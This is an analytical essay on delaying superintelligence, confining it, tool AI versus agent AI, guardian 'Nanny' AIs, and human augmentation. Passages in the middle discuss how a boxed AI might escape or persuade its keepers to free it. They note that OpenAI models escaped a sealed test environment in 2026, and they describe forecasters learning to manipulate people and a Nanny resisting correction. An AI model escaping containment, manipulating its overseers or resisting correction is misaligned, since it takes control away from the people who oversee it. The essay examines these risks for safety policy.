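Amodei has a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 21 million would die during Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay. Without the delay, a superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths only if it could produce treatments and get them to patients almost at once. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulators. Cutting a year from that process might save more lives than would be lost to a 60-day waiting period.

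In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered a far larger loss from delay. If people could eventually settle the surrounding cluster of galaxies, it might support ten billion people around each of ten trillion stars, so every second of delay in getting there would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

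Thorstad objected to this kind of reasoning in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). People who think the risk of extinction is high now usually give no strong reason to expect it to stay low afterwards. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to last about 500 years, and one percentage point of survival is worth about five years of delay instead of ten million. This is a powerful objection to the astronomical numbers, but it weakens the case for pacing much less, since five years is still longer than any delay Anthropic or OpenAI has proposed.

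Bostrom returns to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but considers only what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now living will otherwise die of something. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would end ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. A 3 percent chance of success would then give people 42 years on average, so building superintelligence would be better than never building it unless the risk of killing everyone were above about 97 percent.

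That number compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which no supporter of pacing proposes. A one-year delay is much easier to justify. About 0.75 percent of the people alive today will die within a year. If the chance of success today is 80 percent, it would have to rise to only about 80.6 percent during that year to make up for those deaths. A ten-year delay would make up for the deaths in that time if it cut the risk of disaster from 25 percent to about 19 percent. On these assumptions, even someone who cared only about people already alive could accept the many years of slower progress that Lifland wants, as long as researchers used that time well to improve safety.

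In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers can probably learn most about a system's dangers when they can study the system itself, which is also why Amodei thinks 2026 is a better time to slow down than 2023 was. But it is hard to know when a system is nearly ready. If AI research begins to accelerate, the final stage will be the fastest, and a company that has never practised stopping would have to learn how in a few weeks. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

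Bostrom deliberately left people who have not been born out of the calculation. Including them restores much of the case for caution he made in 2003, because a disaster would end their chances too. The calculation also averages over people with very different interests. A ten-year delay that improves the odds for a child would be bad for most eighty-year-olds, who probably have less than ten years left. Many of them might still accept it for their grandchildren's sake, but a model of life expectancy can't determine whether they would.

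## Once machines are ahead, can they be confined or made to hold others back?

Bans, caps and waiting periods have to work before machines get far ahead of people. If they fail and someone builds a system that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, how much people could still limit would depend partly on how much they could undo.

### What people could take back

A trained model is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The American government was able to make Anthropic suspend its best models in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled the computers that ran them. No government could recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Controls on chips might limit how many copies people could run, but the file would still exist.

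Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants regulators to assume that people will strip every removable safeguard from a widely available model, and that even private models will spread unless their owners secure them very well. He expects any level of AI capability to spread in the long run, because it is software and it is useful. Deleting the leading model wouldn't gain much time. Developers who publish their models' weights have generally been months behind the best private models, so a comparable model would soon be available.

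Dependence can also make a change irreversible, even without superhuman machines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the danger lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before any machine visibly controls anything. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rivals will finish their own versions before anyone can persuade them to stop. In another, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously.

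In his remaining and most ordinary example, weak, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power. A hospital, for example, might start using AI to read scans, order drugs and schedule staff. In the first year, it could go back to the old methods over a weekend. Ten years later, it might employ half as many radiologists, and the people who ran the old system would have retired. Marcus's reassurance that people can still switch the machines off would then be much weaker, because the off switch would still work but using it would kill patients.

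A point of no return is hard to date because it depends on what people are willing to give up. A country at war accepts losses that it would not accept in peacetime, and a disaster caused by AI might have the same effect. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose control gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

### Locking it in

Drexler thought people could confine a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would escape within a few years of the prisoner's own time, or minutes for the masters.

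The example is less convincing than it looks. The prisoner has plenty of time to think but needs the masters for everything else, and would wait almost two years for them to read a single page. The masters also control the computer, and Chalmers points out that they could slow it down while they worked on other systems. That would remove the prisoner's main advantage, but also most of the machine's value to its owner.

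Vinge had a similar objection to building rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. A confined superhuman machine will therefore probably get out if it is left useful, and someone else's machine will beat it if it is restricted enough to be safe.

Chalmers examined the most extreme form of confinement, an AI in a simulated world that nothing can leave, and concluded that it is impossible, or at least pointless. People benefit from the AI only if they can observe it, and what they observe affects what they do. If doctors act on its answer to a medical question, it has already changed the outside world. A superintelligence that could talk to its keepers could tell them how many lives it would save if they let it out. If it had read enough human writing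 to predict how they would react to what they saw, it might not even have to talk to them. The keepers would therefore also have to stop information about people from getting in. Companies have never tried this with today's models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

Experiments on persuasion provide little evidence. Chalmers cites some that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in 2002, in which a person playing an AI tried to convince another person to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI and reported winning the first two times, but he kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell whether his methods would work on a trained guard. Better evidence comes from 2026, when the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face got out of a sealed test environment, even though they were far from surpassing people at everything. Companies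 that can't reliably contain those models have little reason to expect success with much more capable ones.

Chalmers still recommends confinement for early systems. People could study them in a virtual world, then allow limited communication, and only later give them access to the outside world and their own code. He also suggests giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could examine each generation before it built the next. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would never release a superhuman AI. In his reply, Chalmers doubts this approach because someone will probably build an unconfined one eventually, and it would be better if the first were benign. On this view, confinement is a way to test a machine before release, and its value depends on how much people can learn from the tests.

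### Machines that answer but don't act

Another approach is to build machines that have no goals of their own and so no reason to escape. Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed a version of this, in which a large collection of AI services each do a limited task with limited time and resources and then stop. To develop a drug, one service might suggest molecules, another predict side effects and a third plan the trials, with people choosing what to do at each stage. Together the services could do anything a superintelligence could, including improving AI, without any of them pursuing a long-term goal.

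Drexler didn't claim that this would make more independent machines harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. The post adds that once people can build safe general AI out of such tools, others can probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents.

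The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a single powerful system that predicts but doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it "Scientist AI" and divides agency into three properties: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has almost no ability to act, and is trained in a way intended to keep it from forming goals. Its only output is an estimate of how probable something is, given certain conditions.

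Even an AI that only makes forecasts could learn to manipulate people. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, customers panic and withdraw their money, and the bank does fail. If training rewards forecasts that come true, the model may learn to make predictions that cause themselves. Bengio proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which the model gains nothing from the effects of its predictions. The model also learns to distinguish what people claim from what is true. According to *AI Safety* (2026), if a company says its product is safe, the training data record only that the company said so, and the model must work out separately whether the product is safe.

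Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally that such a predictor could honestly forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. Their argument is about a model trained to approximate the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data. It doesn't establish that a real neural network will come close enough to those probabilities on unfamiliar questions, which are the ones people would most want a superhuman predictor to answer. Bengio and his co-authors also acknowledge that someone could make the predictor part of an agent.

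They intend some of these combinations. An agent might propose installing a software update, and the predictor would estimate the chance of serious harm before the agent could go ahead. People would have to decide how much risk to allow. If they allowed a one-in-a-million chance for each action, a system that took a million actions a day at that limit would cause about one serious harm a day. The faster the agents worked, the stricter the limit would have to be. Small errors in the predictor's estimates of rare events could also add up to a dangerous error in the total risk.

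Aguirre defines full artificial general intelligence as a combination of high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes that people build no system that combines all three until they can guarantee its safety. The table applies this rule to some examples.

| System | Autonomous? | General? | Highly intelligent? | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
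| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Allowed |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Drone that races better than any person | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed with great care |
| Superhuman system that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed with great care |
| Full artificial general intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |

Aguirre would support the rule with limits on computing and with strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. Developers could avoid it by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little, because some of the most useful systems are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-4. He concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer.

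In practice, the rule's three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre admits in a note that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. The rule also misses some dangers. An expert system for virology could be narrow and passive but still very dangerous, so he would regulate that kind more strictly. The rule has also become harder to adopt since he proposed it in March 2025, because companies now sell general models that work for hours on their own and surpass people at some tasks. A government enforcing the rule might have to restrict products that people already depend on.

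### Would agents outcompete tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world with only tool AIs, which advise people but don't act for them, would not last. His first reason is economic. People rarely want advice for its own sake. A traveller, for example, would rather have a car that drives to the destination than excellent directions. Human approval also limits how fast the process can go. As the machines improve, companies gain more and more by removing the person.

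Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that checks its results along the way can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. Similarly, an AI that decides which data to study and which experiments to run can learn more from the same resources. Since an agent can always choose just to give an answer, Branwen argues that it should be able to match any tool and sometimes do better.

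The market has largely proved him right. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that companies are building agents because their customers want them, and that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. According to *Tools want to become agents*, if someone asks a powerful planning tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan it finds may be to let it act as an agent and carry out the plan.

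But current models get much of their ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and are trained as agents later. A very capable predictor might therefore remain competitive at science and forecasting, even if agents were better at getting things done. Branwen's claim that an agent can always match a tool also leaves out risk. An agent that is slightly better on average but occasionally breaks into another company's computers may be worse for society. Its owner may still prefer it, because someone else suffers the damage. Strict liability would change that calculation for any company a court could reach.

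Using a predictor to check agents answers his point about speed, because a machine can examine proposed actions much faster than a person can. The owner could keep the agent with only a small delay. But people would set the system's limits in advance instead of approving each action, and they would have to trust one machine's judgement of another. A developer who skipped the checks would still have a slightly faster product, so every proposal to build only tools or supervised agents needs someone to stop unrestricted agents.

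### A guard over other machines

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a machine to delay the Singularity. This Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a huge number of robots. It would protect people from dangerous technology for up to 200 years, a figure Goertzel chose for convenience, while they worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

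Goertzel argued that nobody could halt technological progress, and that small groups would be able to do more damage with fewer resources until human authorities could no longer keep watch. He thought even Kurzweil's narrow bans would probably need a Nanny to enforce them. This is the strongest part of his case, because human inspection gets harder as training gets cheaper.

The Nanny's goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to consider suggestions that it had misunderstood its instructions, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI before its term ended.

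In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark considers twelve futures, including one in which a "Gatekeeper" has a much simpler goal, which is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Its makers would rely on this permanent goal to restrain it, so it could be far more intelligent than the Nanny. People could run their own affairs, but their technology would never advance past the point the Gatekeeper allowed.

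Both guards offer a way out of Vinge's dilemma. A restricted machine loses to unrestricted ones only if someone is free to build them. The guard would prevent that, but it would need a decisive strategic advantage to do so. Goertzel thinks either one group could impose a Nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments could install one by cooperating far more closely than they do now. A rival state would have good reason to sabotage a group that tried to impose one. Governments that could cooperate that closely could probably also enforce a ban on superintelligence, and a ban would be easier to reverse than a Nanny if they had made a mistake.

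Chalmers replied to Goertzel that a Nanny might arrive too late, because it would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. If ordinary AI reached a new level of intelligence every year, and turning an AI into a reliable Nanny took another eighteen months, rivals would have a more intelligent AI before the Nanny was ready. An enormous international project might stay ahead, but one breakaway group could ruin it.

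The Nanny must also stay within its own limits. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel disagreed because he thought the hardest problem was keeping a machine's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigned itself, and the Nanny would not redesign itself. He is probably right that this makes the Nanny easier to build, but its makers would still have to specify its goals correctly the first time. Goertzel admits that the Nanny might misunderstand even its instruction to consider that it might be wrong, and then resist any attempt to fix the mistake.

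Some of the Nanny's instructions also conflict. It must stop anyone from developing technology that could threaten its work, but people are supposed to spend those 200 years learning to build its more intelligent successor. It would have to tell permitted research from dangerous research, as human inspectors would under a ban. But the Nanny would be more intelligent than the researchers, so they couldn't easily tell whether it had stopped a project for a good reason.

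*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes using an upload, a computer copy of a human brain. An upload would be less different from people than an artificial mind, so its values might be easier to understand. But when critics asked why the Nanny wouldn't become a dictator, Goertzel answered that power corrupts because of human psychology, not because of anything true of intelligent systems in general. That answer wouldn't apply to an upload, which would have human psychology.

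Whether a guard avoids the Singularity depends on what people could still control. With a Nanny, machines would have surpassed people, but runaway improvement would not have followed. Life might change slowly enough for people to understand it, and the majority could in principle prevent actions it opposed. That would be a partial escape, though people would depend on the Nanny to judge what the majority wanted. A Gatekeeper might leave daily life even more familiar. But creating it could already have involved an intelligence explosion, and if people later changed their minds about its one rule, they could not overrule the Gatekeeper.

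## Could people keep up by augmenting themselves?

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people in a world with machines more intelligent than any human: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolated people would have little or no contact with the machines. Inferior people would live alongside them, perhaps happily if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. But Chalmers suspects that this arrangement would be unworkable because of the difference in speed, and that it would take away much of what makes human lives significant. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He thinks matching the machines in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely.

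Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building a machine mind. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems, so engineers could add to a working brain without first finding out how to make one. He thought amplification was already happening, mostly unnoticed. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

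Vinge doubted that amplification was safe, because people evolved to treat competition as deadly and an augmented person would keep that instinct while gaining new means to act on it. He thought a mind designed from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". But people also evolved affection and shame, and a designed mind would have nothing like them unless its makers managed to build them in.

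### Working with machines

The simplest kind of amplification is working with a computer. Vinge suggested allowing human–computer teams into chess tournaments, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, organised a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They were unusually good at deciding which positions their programs should examine.

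That partnership lasted only while people could correct the programs. A free program on a phone now plays better than any grandmaster, and a person who overrules it usually makes its play worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all games at the highest level end in draws.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in other work. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone.

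The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one group of experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy and people with 55 percent, and together they managed 69 percent. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

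Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

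Both studies probably make teamwork look slightly worse than it is. When a person and an AI are about equally good, which one scores higher in an experiment depends partly on chance, and the team is then compared with that higher score. This bias is unlikely to explain the large losses that occurred when the AI was clearly better.

People also tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. More experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still dropped. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

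People can fail to notice when a tool isn't helping them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI coding tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may still misjudge how much the tools help.

Dividing up the work seems more promising than having a person approve the machine's answers. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the experiments didn't establish that the division caused the improvement. Such a team can do well as long as the person is better at some part of the job. But the person's share is likely to shrink, because AI improves every few months while the person hardly improves.

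### Connecting brains to computers

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink partly because he thinks people communicate with computers too slowly. His remedy is a brain–computer interface, a device that records the activity of neurons so that software can turn it into words or commands. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that a participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, had communicated at 75 words a minute. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8 percent of the participant's words wrong. Musk promised that within a few years people would communicate this way far faster than anyone can speak, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

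The result comes from one person in the first week of use. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that Neuralink hasn't published a peer-reviewed paper, explained what the participant was asked to say or shown that the performance lasts. The study will include only about six people and mainly tests safety.

Another research programme, BrainGate, has a longer record. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of them wrong. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, can now talk through his implant for twelve hours at a stretch. But these devices restore abilities that people have lost, and a healthy person with a keyboard would gain nothing from them.

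There may also be a limit that no implant can remove. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in or express useful information at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

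People process information at similar rates in other activities. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. One who studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 12. The eyes and other senses collect roughly a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

The same method can compare implants with people and machines. The last row assumes a language model that writes 75 words a second, an ordinary speed for current models. The figures are not reduced for errors.

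| Source of the words | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| BrainGate speech implant, 2024 | 32 | 2.7 |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Person giving a talk | 160 | 13 |
| One copy of a language model | 4,500 | 375 |

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead of an implant. The results so far are consistent with that. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), Neuralink says that people with an ordinary mouse send 8 to 10 bits a second and that its best participant has passed 10. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* advertises more than 200 bits a second, but that figure comes from tests in sheep and measures how much information the implant can carry, not how fast a person can think of something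 to say.

Many people find the estimate of ten bits a second hard to believe, because they seem to see a whole scene in detail at a glance. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table. A better objection is that the activities they list range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45, so ten is a rough average and some activities go several times faster.

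*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that the estimate counts only choices that change the result. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few such choices a second, but their brain also controls dozens of small finger movements that don't count. All the measurements also come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain.

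Jiang still doubts that better implants would speed up communication enormously. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, because they are reading it or because they have decided not to say it. The person has to choose what to say, and more electrodes don't make people choose faster. An implant couldn't load a skill into the brain either, because a pianist's brain has adapted to one pair of hands, and the same pattern of activity wouldn't suit anyone else's.

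Suppose the objections are right and a perfect implant could carry 50 bits a second. People would still be much slower than the machines. A language model writing 75 words a second would produce about 6.5 million words a day, enough to keep 54 people reading for eight hours each. A company can run thousands of copies of such a model.

Directing a machine takes much less information than following its work. As Zheng and Meister observe, a paralysed person can direct a robot with two or three words if the robot infers the rest. The machine then makes most of the decisions, so an implant could help people stay nominally in charge without helping them understand what the machine is doing.

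### Choosing embryos

Clinics that offer in vitro fertilisation often create several embryos and transfer one to the womb. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest genetically predicted IQ. They assumed that these predictions would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos. Choosing the best of two would then add about 4 points on average, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a hundred 19, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

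Real predictions are much less accurate than that. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the top-scoring embryo with the genetic data then available would add only about 2.5 IQ points. Companies already sell this service. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics offered to test up to 100 embryos for as much as $50,000, and claimed a gain of more than six points. Most couples have far fewer embryos to choose from, and no child selected this way is old enough for anyone to check the prediction against their adult IQ.

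A gain of 2.5 IQ points would be impossible to notice in one child, because a person's score can vary by more than that from one test to another. But if every child gained 2.5 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 70 percent. If every child gained 11.5, it would rise more than ninefold. Even then, the children would be within the range of ability that people already have.

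Children born from selected embryos would also need time to grow up. A child conceived in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047 or 2048, after two more decades of AI progress. By comparison, METR's time horizons went from seconds to hours in about four years.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection in a laboratory. Researchers would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from those, and select again. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add as much as 65 points, which could produce people more capable than anyone who has ever lived. Researchers have bred mice from laboratory-made eggs, but no one has confirmed a human birth from them. Even if the technique worked tomorrow, the children would take twenty years to grow up.

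### Copying a brain

An emulated brain would run on the same hardware as an AI, so its owner could speed it up, copy it and alter it. Brain emulation is therefore the only one of these routes that could, in principle, match the speed of machines. Chalmers describes several versions. In the one that many people expect first, which destroys the original brain, technicians freeze the brain, slice it thinly, record every neuron and connection, and build a computer model that behaves the same way.

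In 1986, researchers published the first nearly complete wiring map of an animal's nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024, an international project called FlyWire published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Between the two maps, the number of neurons doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would finish a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons around 2107. Two data points are very weak evidence of a trend, and AI may speed up the work dramatically, since it already does much of the tracing.

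The amount of data is another obstacle. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain that took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger. The finished model could be far smaller than the scans. Zheng and Meister estimate that about 50 terabytes would store the strength of every connection.

A map is also much less than an emulation, because it shows which neurons connect but not everything about how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change as the animal learns. A simplified model based on the fly map has predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. But forty years after the worm map, nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

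Even a perfect copy might not help the person copied. According to Chalmers, that depends on whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious, in which case destructive uploading would simply kill the person. Others, including Chalmers, think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a good enough copy would be conscious. It could still be a different person with the same memories. Gradual uploading, in which tiny devices replaced neurons one at a time, might seem less like dying, but no such devices exist.

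### How the routes compare

| Route | Best result so far | When a healthy adult might benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Working with AI | Better than people alone, but usually worse than the AI when the AI is better | Now |
| Brain interface | 75 words a minute, about half the speed of a talk | Unknown, since Neuralink's devices have no approval even for patients |
| Embryo selection | An estimated gain of a few IQ points | About twenty years after the parents choose |
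| Brain emulation | Simplified models of a fly's brain | Probably not for decades |

Vinge's argument that amplification would be easier has so far proved wrong. He wrote that links carrying even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients, and 33 years later Neuralink's best participant has only just passed 10 bits a second. Engineers had a working brain to start from, but they can't copy it, restart it or run a thousand experiments on it overnight, as they can with software. They also have to avoid injuring the person. AI could eventually improve all these methods, but by then it would already have surpassed people, and they might reach integration only if the machines or their owners chose to help.

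### A race among people

Augmentation would also change how people compete with one another. Some of its gains would reach people who never altered themselves, for example if an augmented researcher found a cure for malaria. Other gains would only help a person outcompete others. If everyone applying for a job had brain surgery for an implant that made them 10 percent better at it, the same person would get the job as if nobody had the implant.

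Most real gains would probably be mixed, which makes refusing difficult. Suppose that a tenth of parents choose embryos and their children gain 11.5 IQ points, with no other difference between the families. Those children would make up about half of all the people with an IQ above 145, or about 16 percent if the gain were only 2.5 points. Other parents might then feel they had to do the same, even if they would have preferred that nobody did. Governments could feel the same pressure from rival countries.

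Vinge took some comfort from the fact that losers today can learn the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. People could catch up on a computer program or a brain implant by buying it later if the price falls, but they couldn't catch up on embryo selection, because nobody can choose the embryo they grew from. A person's position would depend on their parents' decision, and so would their children's if the advantage built up over generations.

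People who accept augmentation may also come to depend on a company. Zheng and Meister describe patients who were left with useless retinal implants after the manufacturers went out of business. El Español reports that Neuralink's engineers have built a way for users to call up Grok, an AI from another of Musk's companies, without using their hands or voice. This could greatly help someone who is paralysed. But if a healthy person relied on such a link to think, whoever ran the service could change that person's abilities with a software update.

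Unaugmented people also couldn't count on sympathy from people who had augmented themselves. Vinge argued that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and he wondered what sympathy it could eventually have for the person it had once been. If it had little, it might have even less for strangers who had never been augmented.

### Raising human ability first

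Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that humanity should halt the race to superintelligence and use the time to try to make people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. Chalmers advises building human-based AI first, if possible. A mind that began as a person would start with roughly human values, so its makers wouldn't have to specify those values from scratch.

The proposal gives a pause a purpose, and it has an advantage over waiting for today's researchers to succeed, since they might fail however long they had. But an ordinary pause would be too short for embryo selection. When the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A ended, the first selected children would be about four years old at most.

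A twenty-year pause would be much harder to enforce. Even if training became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, a run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 30 at the end. Governments would probably have to hold back research on algorithms too until the children were old enough to work.

Altering adults could in theory be faster. Some supporters propose editing hundreds of genes in a living brain, but nobody has shown how to deliver that many edits safely. It is also unclear how much the edits would help, because many of the genes that affect intelligence may do so while the brain is developing.

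More capable people wouldn't necessarily work on safety, either. A person clever enough to solve alignment could probably also find a cheaper way to train AI, and companies would pay well for that. Raising human ability therefore makes a safe outcome more likely only if governments keep the ban in place while people get better at evading it. If the programme produced people far beyond today's range, it would also bring about the Singularity by Vinge's fourth route, with everyone else still unaugmented.

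## Could individuals or communities stay outside the change?

People who stay unaugmented while others pull ahead might hope to stay out of the change. That could mean living without the new technology, escaping its effects, or keeping a say in what its owners and the machines do. In 2026, living without a chatbot takes little more than willpower. Escaping the effects is much harder, since a bank may use AI to judge a loan application from someone who has never touched it, and a new data centre may raise her electricity bill. She can keep a say only if more powerful people or machines pay attention to her. The outcomes that Chalmers calls isolation and inferiority would not give her a say.

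### Living apart today

The Amish, who number more than 400,000 in North America, are the usual example of people who decide for themselves which technologies to use. Each church district of a few dozen families has its own rules, mostly unwritten, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. Districts judge a device by how it would affect the community. Most forbid members to own cars, because cars would scatter families, but let them hire a driver. Many also forbid electricity from the public grid, and their members run workshop tools on compressed air.

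Outsiders limit these choices. In the late 1960s, dairies told Amish farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, to chill their milk in refrigerated tanks or lose their buyers. The bishops accepted tanks that ran on diesel engines, but wouldn't let the dairies collect milk on Sundays. In 1961, federal tax officers seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who had refused to pay into Social Security. Congress exempted self-employed Amish in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A committee of outsiders organised the defence in the school case because the Amish generally avoid court.

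The Amish pay for much of their separate way of life themselves. They give up Social Security benefits in exchange for exemption from the tax, care for their own elderly, and pay local taxes for public schools that few of their children attend. But they depend on other Americans for military defense, hospitals and most of their furniture sales. Congress could repeal the tax exemption, a later court could overrule the decision that lets Amish children leave school after eighth grade, and customers could stop buying the furniture.

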